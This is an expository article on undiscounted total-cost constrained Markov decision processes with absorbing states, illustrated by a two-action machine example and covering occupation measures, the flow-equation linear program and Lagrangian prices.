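# Total-cost constrained Markov decision processes with transient and absorbing states

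## Decision problems that end: the model, its costs and an example

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of making decisions step by step under uncertainty. At each step, a controller observes a state and picks an action. The cost and the probability distribution over the next state depend only on the current state and action, not on earlier history. A constrained MDP has several costs instead of one. The controller minimises the expected value of one cost and must keep the expected values of the others under fixed limits.

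Many tasks of this kind end, for example when a robot reaches its charging point or falls down the stairs. The model represents such an ending by an absorbing state, which the process never leaves and where no further costs arise. The model sums costs over the whole episode without discounting, so a cost at step 500 counts as much as a cost at step 1. Most of the mathematical difficulty comes from this lack of discounting.

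*Heuristic Search in Dual Space for Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, by Trevizan, Thiébaux and colleagues, gives the example of a search-and-rescue drone that should miss as few targets as possible while keeping mission time, battery use and the probability of visiting dangerous areas within limits. Older examples come from telecommunications, where a single controller has to trade off delays, loss probabilities and throughput, according to Routledge's description of Eitan Altman's book on constrained MDPs.

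The version without constraints has had at least four names. According to *An Analysis of Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, by Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, Eaton and Zadeh formulated it first and called it a problem of pursuit, because they wanted to intercept a randomly moving target in the least expected time. Derman called it the first passage problem, and Whittle called it transient programming. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis added the name "stochastic shortest path", which researchers in automated planning still use.

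### A machine with two ways to work

A small example is enough to show most of what follows. A machine has one job to finish and starts in state s. There are two absorbing states, goal and failure. In s the machine can work in one of two ways:

- "Fast" reaches the goal with probability 0.8 and fails with probability 0.2, so the episode is over after one step either way.
- "Careful" reaches the goal with probability 0.24 and fails with probability 0.01. With the remaining probability of 0.75 the machine is still in s and has to choose again.

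Each step costs 1, so the total cost of an episode is its length.

### Policies

A policy is a rule for choosing actions. The most general kind is a history-dependent policy, which Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2023), in *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes*, define as a sequence of probability distributions over actions, one for each step, where each distribution may depend on every state and action so far. A Markov policy depends only on the current state and the step number (e.g. "careful for three steps, then fast"). A stationary policy depends only on the current state, though it may still choose at random. A deterministic stationary policy always chooses the same action in a given state. The machine has only two of these, always fast and always careful, but it has a continuum of stationary policies, one for each probability of choosing "fast" in s.

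A controller does not need to remember past states and actions to achieve the same expected total costs. *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with a cemetery* (Piunovskiy and Zhang, 2023), which calls the absorbing state a "cemetery", cites the Derman–Strauch lemma to show this. For every policy, there is a Markov policy, which uses only the current state and the step number, with the same joint distribution of state and action at each step. An expected total cost is a sum over steps of expectations that depend only on those distributions, so the two policies have the same expected total costs. Whether the controller can also ignore the step number is a harder question, and the answer depends on what the model assumes about how the process ends.

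In another kind of policy, the mixed policy, the controller draws a deterministic policy at random before the first step and follows it until the end. For example, the controller might toss a coin once to decide whether to work fast throughout or carefully throughout. If the controller instead tosses the coin again at every return to s, the policy is stationary and its costs are different, as the figures below show.

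### The hitting time and the total cost

Write x_t for the state and a_t for the action at step t. The hitting time T is the number of steps until the process enters an absorbing state:

T = min{t ≥ 0 : x_t is absorbing}, with T = ∞ if that never happens.

For a cost function c_j, the expected total cost of a policy π from a fixed starting state is

C_j(π) = E[ c_j(x_0, a_0) + c_j(x_1, a_1) + … + c_j(x_{T−1}, a_{T−1}) ],

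and the constrained problem is to minimise C_0(π) over all policies subject to C_j(π) ≤ d_j for j = 1, …, J, where the d_j are the limits. Piunovskiy and Zhang let the sum run to infinity instead of to T − 1. It comes to the same thing, since every cost in the absorbing state is zero. If each step costs 1, the expected total cost is E[T].

These limits hold for averages. As Trevizan and colleagues point out, a particular run may exceed a limit that the policy respects in expectation.

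The expected total cost is always defined when costs are non-negative, though it may be infinite. If costs can also be negative, it may be undefined, because the positive and negative costs may both have infinite expected sums. Dufour and Piunovskiy (2013), in *The Expected Total Cost Criterion for Markov Decision Processes Under Constraints*, therefore count a policy as feasible only if, for each cost function, either the positive part or the negative part has a finite expected sum.

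### What a fixed policy costs

Under a fixed stationary policy, the states follow an ordinary Markov chain. Let Q be the matrix of transition probabilities among the live (non-absorbing) states, and R the matrix of transition probabilities from live states to absorbing ones.

The entry of Qⁿ in row i and column j is the probability that a chain which started in i is in j after n steps. Adding these probabilities over all n gives the expected number of visits to j, with the start itself counted as a visit:

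N = I + Q + Q² + Q³ + … = (I − Q)⁻¹.

The second equality is the matrix form of the geometric series. If one multiplies I + Q + … + Qⁿ by I − Q, everything cancels except I − Qⁿ⁺¹. The leftover power vanishes as n grows, provided that the chain can get from every live state to some absorbing state. Three quantities then follow from N:

- the expected number of steps to the end is N1, where 1 is a column of ones;
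- the expected total cost is Nc, where c lists the expected one-step cost in each live state;
- the probabilities of ending in each absorbing state are the entries of NR.

Feinberg and Huang (2017), in *On the Reduction of Total-Cost and Average-Cost MDPs to Discounted MDPs*, define total cost by the same series, the sum of the terms Qⁿc. They also allow rows of Q that sum to more than 1, to model populations that multiply. When the entries of Q are ordinary probabilities, a row of N sums to the expected lifetime of the process. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau prove the corresponding identity for far more general state spaces. They define the occupation measure of a policy as the expected number of times it takes each action in each state before the episode ends. The total mass of this measure is E[T], because each step before the end counts as one visit.

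One check with more than one live state is to count the flips of a fair coin until heads, tails, heads comes up in succession. The live states are "nothing useful yet", "heads" and "heads, tails", so Q is a 3 × 3 matrix, and N1 gives an average of 10 flips from the start.

The machine has a single live state, s, so Q is a single number. Under "always fast", Q = 0 and N = 1. Under "always careful", Q = 0.75 and N = 1/(1 − 0.75) = 4, so the machine is in s four times on average. It then reaches the goal with probability 4 × 0.24 = 0.96 and fails with probability 4 × 0.01 = 0.04. Tossing a fair coin at every visit to choose between fast and careful gives Q = 0.375 and N = 1.6. Tossing the coin only once, at the start, gives figures that are the averages of the first two rows in the table.

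| Policy | Expected steps | Probability of failure | Probability of reaching the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Always careful | 4 | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| One coin toss at the start | 2.5 | 0.12 | 0.88 |
| A fresh toss at every visit to s | 1.6 | 0.168 | 0.832 |

The two coin policies differ because a careful step usually leaves the machine in s, where the policy that tosses the coin again at each step can still choose "fast". That policy chooses "fast" at some point in 80% of episodes, compared with 50% for the policy that tosses only once.

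### Failure as a cost

A limit on the probability of failure can be written as a limit on an expected total cost. Suppose a second cost is 1 on the step that enters the failure state and 0 on every other step. The process can enter that state at most once, so this cost totals 1 over an episode if the machine fails and 0 if it doesn't. Its expected total is therefore the probability of failure.

The failure cost depends on where a step leads, while the costs in the model depend only on the state and the action. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis handle the general case by replacing the cost of the transition with its expected value given the state and the action. For the failure cost, that expected value is the chance of failing on this step, which is 0.2 for "fast" and 0.01 for "careful". Four expected visits at 0.01 each give a total of 0.04, as before.

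The charge must fall on entry to the failure state. If the model instead charged 1 for every step spent there, any policy with a chance of failing would have an infinite expected total, and no limit on that total could separate a 1% risk from a 90% risk. Charging on entry gives the probability of failure because failure is final, so the state is entered at most once. The drone of Trevizan and colleagues may fly into a dangerous area, leave it and fly in again. A charge on each entry would then add up to the expected number of entries, which can be larger than the probability of entering at all. The modeller can fix this by recording in the state whether the drone has already been in the area and charging only for the first entry.

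Other events that can happen at most once, such as reaching the goal or getting stuck in a dead end, work the same way. A dead end is a state from which no policy can reach the goal. Trevizan and colleagues compute the probability of getting stuck in one as a sum of expected flows into dead ends.

### Two tasks

The main task for the machine is to minimise the expected number of steps while keeping the probability of failure at or below 0.10. "Always fast" takes one step but fails with probability 0.20, which breaks the limit. "Always careful" fails with probability only 0.04 but takes four steps. These are the only two deterministic stationary policies. This situation is typical of constrained problems. Schmalz and Trevizan (2025), in *Solving Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Scalarisation*, note that some have no deterministic optimum, because a mixture of policies can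 satisfy a limit on average even when some of those policies would break it on their own.

Whatever action the machine takes in this task, each step ends the episode with probability at least 0.25. Under every policy, including history-dependent ones, the chance of still being in s after n steps is therefore at most 0.75ⁿ, and the expected length of the episode is at most 4.

A variant of the example removes that safeguard by replacing "careful" with "wait", which has zero cost and keeps the machine in s with probability 1. "Fast" is unchanged. The goal is now to maximise the probability of reaching the goal state, regardless of the number of steps, while keeping the probability of failure at most 0.10 as before. In the notation above, the main cost is −1 on entering the goal state and 0 otherwise.

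A machine that always waits never finishes. Its Q is 1, so I − Q is 0 and has no inverse, and both T and the expected number of visits to s are infinite. Both costs in the task are still finite, because the machine never fails and never reaches the goal.

The equations usually used in place of the matrix formula also need care here, because they can have more than one solution. *Relation between Hitting Times and Probabilities for Imprecise Markov Chains* (2026) gives the standard rule that expected hitting times and hitting probabilities are the smallest non-negative solutions of their respective linear systems. For the waiting machine, the expected time h satisfies h = 1 + h, whose only solution is h = ∞. The probability p of ever reaching the goal satisfies p = p, which is true of every number, so the rule is needed to pick out the correct answer, 0.

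Stopping problems, in which nothing happens until the controller decides to stop, have the same structure. Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis exclude them from their theory because a policy that never stops doesn't have infinite cost. Bertsekas and Yu (2013), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problems Under Weak Conditions*, later studied cycles with zero or negative cost and found that a policy that never ends may be optimal.

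### What keeps the sum finite

For a fixed stationary policy with finitely many states, the expected time to the end is finite exactly when the process ends with probability 1. If an ending is certain from every live state, then for some number of steps, the chance of ending within that many steps is at least a fixed positive amount from any of them. The probability that the process is still running after n such stretches therefore falls at least geometrically in n. This can fail with infinitely many states. For example, a symmetric random walk on the whole numbers is certain to reach zero, but the expected time is infinite.

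Optimisation adds a difficulty because the controller chooses among policies, and under some of them the process may never end. Papers differ in what they assume about these policies to keep the undiscounted total cost well defined.

One answer is to require that every policy end the episode in finite expected time. This holds in transient models, which Feinberg and Huang trace to Veinott and Pliska, and in absorbing models, which they credit to Hordijk. Planning researchers such as Schmalz and Trevizan require only that some policy reach the goal with certainty from each state and that any policy that might never reach it have an infinite main cost. Dufour and Piunovskiy don't assume that the process ends, and accept that the expected number of visits may be infinite even under an optimal policy. The remaining answer is to discount, multiplying the cost at step t by the t-th power of a number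 γ below 1. Piunovskiy and Zhang interpret discounting as an outside event that may kill the process at each step with the same probability.

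## Requiring every policy to end the episode

The most direct way to keep undiscounted totals finite is to assume that the episode ends under every policy. Suppose that E[T] is finite under every policy and that the absolute value of a cost is at most c̄ on each step. The expected total of that cost then lies between −c̄·E[T] and c̄·E[T]. It is well defined even if the cost is sometimes negative, because the positive and negative parts both have finite expected sums.

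The assumption restricts only the transitions, so a modeller who has checked it once can add a limit on battery use, or turn a penalty into a constraint, without checking it again. It also rules out the waiting machine, which can meet any limit on its probability of failure by never attempting the job. Finally, it lets the controller ignore the step number, because Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau prove that if E[T] is finite under every policy, each policy has a stationary counterpart with the same occupation measure, and hence the same expected total for every bounded cost.

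Veinott's transient models had finitely many states and actions, while Pliska's allowed general state spaces. Altman and others added constraints to Hordijk's absorbing models. In *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*, Altman also used finite models to approximate transient models with infinitely many states.

### Which models count as transient or absorbing

Authors use the same terms for conditions of different strength. Altman (1999), in *Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, distinguishes transient from absorbing models, and Feinberg and Huang (2017), in *Reduction of total-cost and average-cost MDPs with weakly continuous transition probabilities*, restate the distinction in words. Later authors added a uniform version. In the list below, (T − n)⁺ is the number of steps left after step n, or zero if the episode has already ended.

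- A model is transient if the expected number of visits to each live state is finite under every policy.
- A model is absorbing if E[T] is finite under every policy.
- An absorbing model is uniformly absorbing if the largest value of E[(T − n)⁺] over all policies (strictly, the supremum) tends to 0 as n grows.
- A model has a uniform Lyapunov function if some function μ ≥ 1 of the state meets three conditions. (a) For every live state x and action a, μ(x) is at least 1 plus the expected value of μ at the next live state, with μ counted as 0 if the episode ends. (b) That expected value is continuous in the action. (c) Under every deterministic stationary policy, the expected value of μ at step t, again counted as 0 after the end, tends to 0 as t grows.

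Every absorbing model is transient, since the visits to one state can't outnumber the steps in the episode. Uniformly absorbing models are absorbing by definition. *On the continuity of the projection mapping from strategic measures* (Piunovskiy and Zhang, 2023) cites Altman's proof that a uniform Lyapunov function makes a model uniformly absorbing from each starting state when there are countably many states, the action set is compact and the transition probabilities are continuous in the action.

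A finite expected lifetime from each starting state does not guarantee a finite expected lifetime when the starting state is random. Piunovskiy and Zhang give an example with live states 1, 2, 3, … and no choice of action. From state x the episode ends with probability 2⁻ˣ at each step, and otherwise the process stays in x. The expected lifetime from x is 2ˣ, which is finite for every x, and μ(x) = 2ˣ is a uniform Lyapunov function. If the starting state is x with probability (2/5)(3/5)ˣ⁻¹, then state x contributes (4/5)(6/5)ˣ⁻¹ to the expected lifetime. These contributions grow with x, so their sum is infinite and the model isn't absorbing for this starting distribution.

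Altman's definition of "absorbing" differs slightly from the one above. It doesn't require the target state to be absorbing, and it looks for the first visit at step 1 or later, so a process that starts in the target has to return to it. If the process can't leave the target, the two definitions agree.

Feinberg and Huang use "transient" for a stronger condition than Altman's "absorbing". They require a weight function V ≥ 1 on the states and a constant K such that, for every starting state x and every deterministic stationary policy, the expected sum of V over the episode is at most K·V(x). If V = 1 everywhere, the expected lifetime is at most K from every state under every such policy. Altman's definition of "transient" requires only that the expected number of visits to each state be finite, and this number need not be bounded across policies or starting states.

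In an absorbing model with a fixed start, E[T] is finite under every policy, and these values also have a common upper bound. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau take this result from earlier work, and it can be proved by contradiction. If there were no common bound, then for each k = 1, 2, … there would be a policy πₖ under which E[T] is at least 2ᵏ. A controller could draw k with probability 2⁻ᵏ before the first step and then follow πₖ. Each k would add at least 1 to the expected time, making it infinite. Some history-dependent policy reproduces this behaviour exactly, so the model would not be absorbing.

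### Finitely many states

With finitely many states and actions, these distinctions disappear, and it's enough to check deterministic stationary policies. Suppose the model has n live states and, under every deterministic stationary policy, the process has a positive probability of eventually being absorbed from each of them. Then E[T] has a finite bound that holds for all policies, including those that randomise or use the whole history.

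The proof starts with the set of all live states. In each round, it deletes every state in which each action has a positive probability of leaving the current set, and it stops when a round deletes nothing.

Suppose some states are left at that point. Each has an action that keeps the process among the remaining states with certainty. Choosing that action in each state gives a deterministic stationary policy that never ends the episode, which contradicts the assumption. So no states are left, and since every round deletes at least one state, the procedure takes at most n rounds.

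Each state's level is the round in which it was deleted. In each live state, every action has probability at least δ of ending the episode or moving to a state of lower level, where δ is the smallest positive transition probability in the model. From any live state, at most n such moves in a row end the episode. Since the bound δ holds for every action, regardless of past states and actions, the episode ends within n steps with probability at least p = δⁿ under every policy.

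If the process is still live after n steps, the same bound applies to the next n steps. Hence P(T > mn) ≤ (1 − p)ᵐ for m = 0, 1, 2, …. Summing P(T > t) over all t, in blocks of n, gives

E[T] ≤ n[1 + (1 − p) + (1 − p)² + …] = n/p.

For the coin that has to show heads, tails, heads, n = 3 and δ = 1/2, so p = 1/8 and the bound is 24 flips. The true average is 10. In general, δⁿ is a very conservative choice of p, and any larger valid value gives a tighter bound. For the machine, p = 0.25 gives the earlier bound of 4 steps, which the "always careful" policy attains.

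The argument relies on there being finitely many actions. Suppose there is one live state, and action k = 1, 2, 3, … ends the episode with probability 2⁻ᵏ. A deterministic stationary policy repeats one action, so it ends the episode after 2ᵏ steps on average. But if a controller takes action 1, then 2, then 3 and so on, the episode continues forever with probability (1/2)(3/4)(7/8)…, or about 0.29.

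In a finite model, the conditions defined above are therefore equivalent when required from every starting state. If the episode can continue forever under some deterministic stationary policy, the expected number of visits to some state is infinite, so the model isn't transient even in Altman's sense. If no such policy exists, the lifetime from every state is at most n/p, which is Feinberg and Huang's condition with V = 1 and K = n/p.

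The proof also gives a test for whether every policy ends the episode. The test takes at most n rounds and checks each possible transition at most once per round, so the work is at most proportional to n times the number of transitions. The result depends only on which transitions are possible, not on their exact probabilities.

In the machine's first task, the test deletes s in the first round because both "fast" and "careful" may end the episode. In the variant with "wait", it deletes nothing because waiting always keeps the machine in s. In general, the states that remain are those from which the controller can keep the episode going forever.

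Feinberg and Huang's finite models are more general because their transition rates may add up to more than 1, so the sizes of the rates also matter. They cite a strongly polynomial test attributed to Eric Denardo. The number of arithmetic operations it needs grows at most polynomially with the numbers of states and actions, however many digits the rates have. By contrast, they note that it is NP-hard to check whether the chain has a single recurrent class under every policy, which one often wants to know for problems with long-run average costs.

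### An inequality that bounds the remaining cost

With infinitely many states the deletion procedure may never finish. Feinberg and Huang use an inequality instead. They prove that a model is transient in their sense exactly when some function μ, with V(x) ≤ μ(x) ≤ K·V(x), satisfies

μ(x) ≥ V(x) + Σ q(y|x,a) μ(y)

for every live state x and every action a. Here q(y|x,a) is the probability of moving from x to y under action a, and the sum runs over live states only. The modeller picks V large enough for the costs at hand, so that |c(x,a)| ≤ c̄·V(x) for some constant c̄. This allows costs that grow with the state, such as a charge for every job waiting in a queue.

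One can think of μ(x) as a budget that is large enough to pay V(x) now and still leave, on average, the budget needed in the next state. To prove that it covers the whole episode, start in x under any policy and apply the inequality at the first state, then at the second, and so on. After N steps this gives

μ(x) ≥ E[V(x₀) + V(x₁) + … + V(x_{N−1})] + E[μ(x_N)],

where V and μ count as zero once the episode is over. The last term can't be negative, so dropping it leaves a valid bound. Letting N grow shows that the expected sum of V over the episode is at most μ(x). The expected total cost is therefore at most c̄·μ(x) in size. The argument covers history-dependent policies, because the inequality holds for whichever action the policy takes.

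If V = 1, the sum of V is the number of steps, and μ(x) is an upper bound on the expected remaining lifetime from x. For the machine, "fast" requires μ(s) ≥ 1, and "careful" requires μ(s) ≥ 1 + 0.75μ(s), or μ(s) ≥ 4. The smallest solution, 4, is the longest expected lifetime under any policy. "Wait" would require μ(s) ≥ 1 + μ(s), which no finite number satisfies.

Feinberg and Huang also show how to construct μ by starting with u = V and repeatedly replacing u(x) in each state with the largest value of V(x) + Σ q(y|x,a)u(y) over the actions. This gives an increasing sequence, and in a transient model its limit stays below K·V and satisfies the inequality. For the machine with V = 1, the sequence begins 1, 1.75, 2.31, 2.73 and converges to 4.

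The upper bound μ ≤ K·V has a useful consequence. It means that V(x) is at least μ(x)/K, so the inequality gives

Σ q(y|x,a) μ(y) ≤ (1 − 1/K) μ(x).

Each step thus multiplies the expected budget by at most 1 − 1/K, so after n steps it is at most (1 − 1/K)ⁿμ(x). Feinberg and Huang also use this decrease to rewrite the model as a discounted one. Since V ≥ 1, the budget bounds the expected number of steps left, which therefore goes to zero at this geometric rate or faster under every policy. A model that is transient in Feinberg and Huang's sense, with ordinary probabilities, is therefore uniformly absorbing from every starting state.

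The converse fails. In Piunovskiy and Zhang's example, the process stays in its starting state x until it ends, which happens with probability 2⁻ˣ at each step. The model is uniformly absorbing from each starting state, but the expected sum of V is 2ˣ·V(x), and no single K satisfies 2ˣ·V(x) ≤ K·V(x) for all x, for any choice of V.

### Two examples with infinitely many states

A walk on the whole numbers that always moves from i to i + 1 visits each state at most once, so it is transient in Altman's sense. It never ends, so it isn't absorbing. A cost of 1 per step has an infinite total, although a cost of 2⁻ⁱ in state i adds up to 2 if the walk starts at 0. The model must therefore be absorbing for every bounded cost to have a finite total, and finite expected visits to each state aren't enough. Feinberg and Huang's condition excludes the walk because V is at least 1 in every state, so its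 sum along the walk is infinite.

The other example concerns the gap between absorbing and uniformly absorbing models. The controller makes one choice, in the starting state, among actions n = 1, 2, 3, …. Action n takes one step. With probability 1/n it leads to a path that takes another n steps, and otherwise the episode ends at once. The expected time is

E[T] = 1 + (1/n)·n = 2

for every n, and it stays at 2 if the controller picks n at random. The model is absorbing, with the same expected time under every policy.

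This model isn't uniformly absorbing. For a step m ≥ 1 and an action n ≥ m, the episode lasts n + 1 steps with probability 1/n, so the expected number of steps left after step m is (n + 1 − m)/n. For each action the expected remaining time eventually drops to zero, but at every m it is close to 1 for actions n much larger than m.

Now add a limit action, ∞, that always ends the episode at once. Action n does so with probability 1 − 1/n, which tends to 1 as n grows, so its transition probabilities converge to those of the limit action. But the expected time stays at 2 for every finite n instead of converging to 1, its value under the limit action, because the longer path becomes rarer as it lengthens and always adds one expected step.

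Such a jump can leave a constrained problem without an optimal policy, even when every cost is bounded and continuous in the action. Suppose the controller must minimise the probability of entering a path while keeping the expected time at 2 or more. Expressed as a limit on a cost, the time constraint charges −1 per step and requires an expected total of at most −2. Every finite n satisfies the constraint and enters a path with probability 1/n, so the probability can be made arbitrarily close to 0. Only the limit action makes it exactly 0, but that action violates the constraint. Randomising doesn't help, because any weight on the limit action brings the expected time below 2.

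A similar jump occurs with only two actions, rather than infinitely many, in Piunovskiy and Zhang's second example. The live states are again 1, 2, 3, …, and the process starts in 1. The actions are called "stay" and "advance" here for readability. "Stay" ends the episode with probability 2⁻ˣ in state x and otherwise leaves the process there. "Advance" ends it with probability 1/2 and otherwise moves the process to x + 1. Under the policy that advances in states 1 to n and stays from then on, the process reaches state n + 1 with probability 2⁻ⁿ and then spends 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps there on average, which contributes 2 to the expected time. The earlier states contribute 2 − 2¹⁻ⁿ, so the total is 4 − 2¹⁻ⁿ.

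If the goal is to make the episode last as long as possible, each additional advance before staying increases the total slightly, and the total approaches 4. But advancing forever gives a total of only 2. No policy attains 4, so this problem has no optimal policy either, even without constraints.

The two examples also show why a uniform Lyapunov function needs conditions beyond the inequality. In Piunovskiy and Zhang's model, μ(x) = 2 + 2ˣ satisfies the inequality with V = 1, so expected lifetimes are finite. Condition (c) fails because, under "always advance", the probability of still being live halves at each step while μ roughly doubles, so the expected value of μ does not tend to 0. In the model with the paths, condition (c) holds because every path is finite, but continuity fails. μ must be at least n at the start of the path that action n may enter, so its expected value is at least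 1 after action n but 0 after the limit action.

Feinberg and Rothblum claimed in 2012 that the set of occupation measures is compact in every absorbing model with compact actions and suitably continuous transitions. Piunovskiy and Zhang refuted this with their example. Such a model has a compact set of occupation measures exactly when it is uniformly absorbing. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau proved this equivalence under one standard continuity condition, and *Further remarks on absorbing Markov decision processes* (Zhang and Zheng, 2024) reports it for two.

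*Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* (Feinberg and Piunovskiy, 2018) seems to have introduced the uniform definition, and it used the definition to remove the need for randomisation in some models. If no single state has positive probability, either at the start or after any action, then for every policy and every list of bounded costs, some deterministic stationary policy has the same expected totals. The deterministic policy may differ from one list to another. The machine doesn't meet this condition because it starts in s with probability 1.

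### Tasks that allow loitering

The main objection to all these conditions is that many real tasks allow waiting. A drone can hover, and a robot can stand still while a person walks past. In a finite model, a single action that is certain to keep the process in the same live state breaks the assumption, even if no sensible controller would repeat it forever. Removing the action may be a bad idea, since standing still is sometimes a robot's safest option.

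The assumption is also stronger than some of the results built on it require. *Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Total Expected Cost Criteria* extends the linear programming method from transient models to general ones by assuming that every cost is strictly positive. *The expected total cost criterion for Markov decision processes under constraints: a convex analytic approach* (Dufour, Horiguchi and Piunovskiy, 2012) proves that optimal policies exist for certain models with non-negative costs, which need not be transient or absorbing.

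A small change to the model can restore the assumption. One such change is a time limit of H steps. The state then has to include the number of steps left, which multiplies the number of live states by up to H, and μ can equal the number of steps left. Another is to end the episode with a small probability ε at each step, whatever the controller does. The constant μ = 1/ε then satisfies the inequality with V = 1, because 1 + (1 − ε)/ε = 1/ε. An episode therefore lasts at most 1/ε steps on average under any policy. Discounted models have this form, and Feinberg and Huang describe them as absorbing models with a geometrically distributed lifetime.

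Either change alters the task, because episodes can now end with the job unfinished, and the modeller has to decide how to count them. If the machine that always works carefully is stopped after 4 steps, it is still in s with probability 0.75⁴, or about 0.32. If unfinished episodes don't count as failures, the probability of failure falls from 0.04 to about 0.027, though no step has become safer. If they do count, it rises to about 0.34, above the limit of 0.10, and the machine needs at least 10 steps to meet that limit.

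A deadline can also change which action is best. With one step left, "careful" reaches the goal with probability 0.24 and "fast" with probability 0.8. If the aim is to finish the job, the deadline therefore creates a reason to take the riskier action just before time runs out.

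## The linear program over expected visits

When every policy ends the episode in finite expected time, the constrained problem reduces to a linear program. Each unknown ρ(x,a) is the expected number of times the controller takes action a in live state x before the episode ends, and together these values form the occupation measure. Piunovskiy and Zhang trace the modern version of this method, the "convex analytic approach", to Vivek Borkar's work and note that it also handles discounted and long-run average costs.

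### The flow equation

Let η(y) be the probability that the episode starts in y. Let ρ(y) be the expected number of visits to y, which is the sum of ρ(y,a) over all actions. A visit to y either starts the episode or follows a move from some live state x. Starts contribute η(y). For the moves, the probability of taking a in x at step t and then landing in y is P(x_t = x, a_t = a)·q(y|x,a). This holds even for policies that use the whole history, because the next state depends only on x and a. Adding these probabilities over all t gives ρ(x,a)·q(y|x,a), so for every live state y

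ρ(y) = η(y) + Σ q(y|x,a) ρ(x,a),

where the sum runs over live states x and actions a. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau call this the characteristic equation. The name "flow equation" is more descriptive, since visits to a state equal starts there plus expected arrivals.

The costs are even simpler. Each time the controller takes a in x, it pays c_j(x,a), so the expected total is

C_j(π) = Σ c_j(x,a) ρ(x,a).

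This is linear in ρ, and so is the flow equation. The constrained problem therefore becomes:

- minimise Σ c_0(x,a) ρ(x,a)
- subject to the flow equation for every live state y,
- Σ c_j(x,a) ρ(x,a) ≤ d_j for j = 1, …, J,
- and ρ(x,a) ≥ 0 for all x and a.

The change of variables matters because costs are not linear in a policy's action probabilities. If the policy chooses "fast" with probability p at every visit to s, the machine's expected number of steps is 1/(0.25 + 0.75p).

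The program has one unknown per state-action pair, one equation per live state and one inequality per limit. A model with a million states and five actions has five million unknowns, so planning researchers use search algorithms that build only part of the program.

### Why a stationary policy is enough

Every policy's expected visits satisfy the flow equation. To turn a solution of the program back into a policy, the controller can read off how often each action occurs in each state. Given the occupation measure ρ of any policy π, let σ be the stationary policy that plays action a in state x with probability

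σ(a|x) = ρ(x,a)/ρ(x).

This is the share of π's visits to x on which π takes a. In states that π never visits, σ may do anything.

In an absorbing model, σ is the stationary counterpart from the previous section, with the same occupation measure as π. With countably many states, Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau's proof goes as follows. Let Q be the matrix of transition probabilities among live states under σ, and treat ρ and η as row vectors with one entry per live state. Since ρ(x,a) = ρ(x)σ(a|x), the flow equation becomes ρ = η + ρQ. Substituting the right-hand side for ρ again and again gives

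ρ = η(I + Q + … + Qᵗ⁻¹) + ρQᵗ.

As t grows, the first term on the right tends to the expected visits under σ. We still have to prove that ρQᵗ tends to 0. Its entries add up to the sum over x of ρ(x) times the probability that the process, started in x under σ, is still running after t steps. In the limit, this becomes the sum over x of ρ(x) times the probability that the process never ends when started in x under σ.

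Suppose the limit is positive. Then under σ, the process has a positive chance of running forever from some state x with ρ(x) > 0. Since π visits x with positive probability at some step, a controller could follow π up to that step and σ afterwards. The process would then have a positive chance of never ending, which contradicts the fact that E[T] is finite under every policy in an absorbing model. So the limit is zero, and σ visits each state as often as π does. It also divides the visits among the actions in the same proportions, so the two occupation measures agree.

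For example, suppose the machine works carefully for three steps and then fast. It takes 1 + 0.75 + 0.5625 = 2.3125 careful steps on average, and it reaches the fast step with probability 0.75³, or about 0.422. The stationary counterpart chooses "fast" with probability 0.422/2.734, or about 0.154, at every visit.

Without the assumption on E[T], a nonstationary transient policy may have no stationary counterpart with the same occupation measure. *Notes on equivalent stationary policies in Markov decision processes with total rewards* (1996) constructs models where this happens. Piunovskiy and Zhang prove that a counterpart exists whenever the policy's own expected episode length is finite, even if episodes under other policies never end. The policies in the 1996 examples must therefore have infinite expected episode length.

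### Solving the machine's task

The machine has two unknowns, ρ_fast and ρ_careful, both for the state s. A careful step returns it to s with probability 0.75 and a fast step never does, so the flow equation is

ρ_fast + ρ_careful = 1 + 0.75·ρ_careful, or ρ_fast + 0.25·ρ_careful = 1.

The limit on the probability of failure is

0.2·ρ_fast + 0.01·ρ_careful ≤ 0.10,

and the controller minimises ρ_fast + ρ_careful. The flow equation gives ρ_careful = 4(1 − ρ_fast). With this substitution, the expected number of steps is 4 − 3ρ_fast and the probability of failure is 0.04 + 0.16ρ_fast. Fast steps save time, so the controller should raise ρ_fast until the failure probability reaches 0.10. This happens at ρ_fast = 0.375, where ρ_careful = 2.5 and the expected number of steps is 2.875.

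The stationary policy that achieves this plays "fast" with probability 0.375/2.875, or about 0.13, at each visit to s. The probability that it plays "fast" at some point in the episode is 0.375. If the machine played "fast" with probability 0.375 at each visit, it would fail with probability about 0.15 and exceed the limit.

A mixed policy that chooses "always fast" with probability 0.375 before the first step, and "always careful" otherwise, does equally well. It takes 0.375 fast steps and 0.625 × 4 = 2.5 careful steps on average, so it has the same occupation measure as the stationary policy. Another policy with this occupation measure works carefully for three steps and then, if it is still in s, tosses a biased coin once. With probability 5/9 it works fast on the fourth step. Otherwise it takes one more careful step and, if still in s, works fast on the fifth.

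| Optimal policy | Expected steps | Probability of failure | Probability of more than 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary, "fast" with probability 0.13 at each visit | 2.875 | 0.10 | 0.014 |
| Mixed, "always fast" with probability 0.375 | 2.875 | 0.10 | 0.035 |
| Careful for three steps, then one biased coin | 2.875 | 0.10 | 0 |

The policies differ in the last column because an occupation measure fixes expected totals but not the distribution of episode lengths. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum, in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs*, cite an example of a randomised stationary policy whose distribution over whole histories no mixture of deterministic stationary policies can reproduce. They also report a theorem of Feinberg and Shwartz that covers policies like the one in the last row. If some policy can meet all J limits in a discounted model, then some optimal policy becomes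 deterministic and stationary after finitely many steps. Before that, it uses at most J more actions, counted over all states and steps, than a deterministic Markov policy would.

### The price of the failure limit

Instead of imposing a limit, one can charge for the constrained cost. The Lagrangian method chooses a price λ_j ≥ 0 for each limit and minimises

C_0(π) + Σ λ_j (C_j(π) − d_j)

over all policies, without constraints. A policy that meets the limits has C_j(π) − d_j ≤ 0, so the charges can't raise its cost above C_0(π). The minimum is therefore a lower bound on the optimal cost of the constrained problem for any choice of prices. The dual problem is to find the prices that make this bound as high as possible, and any shortfall that remains is the duality gap.

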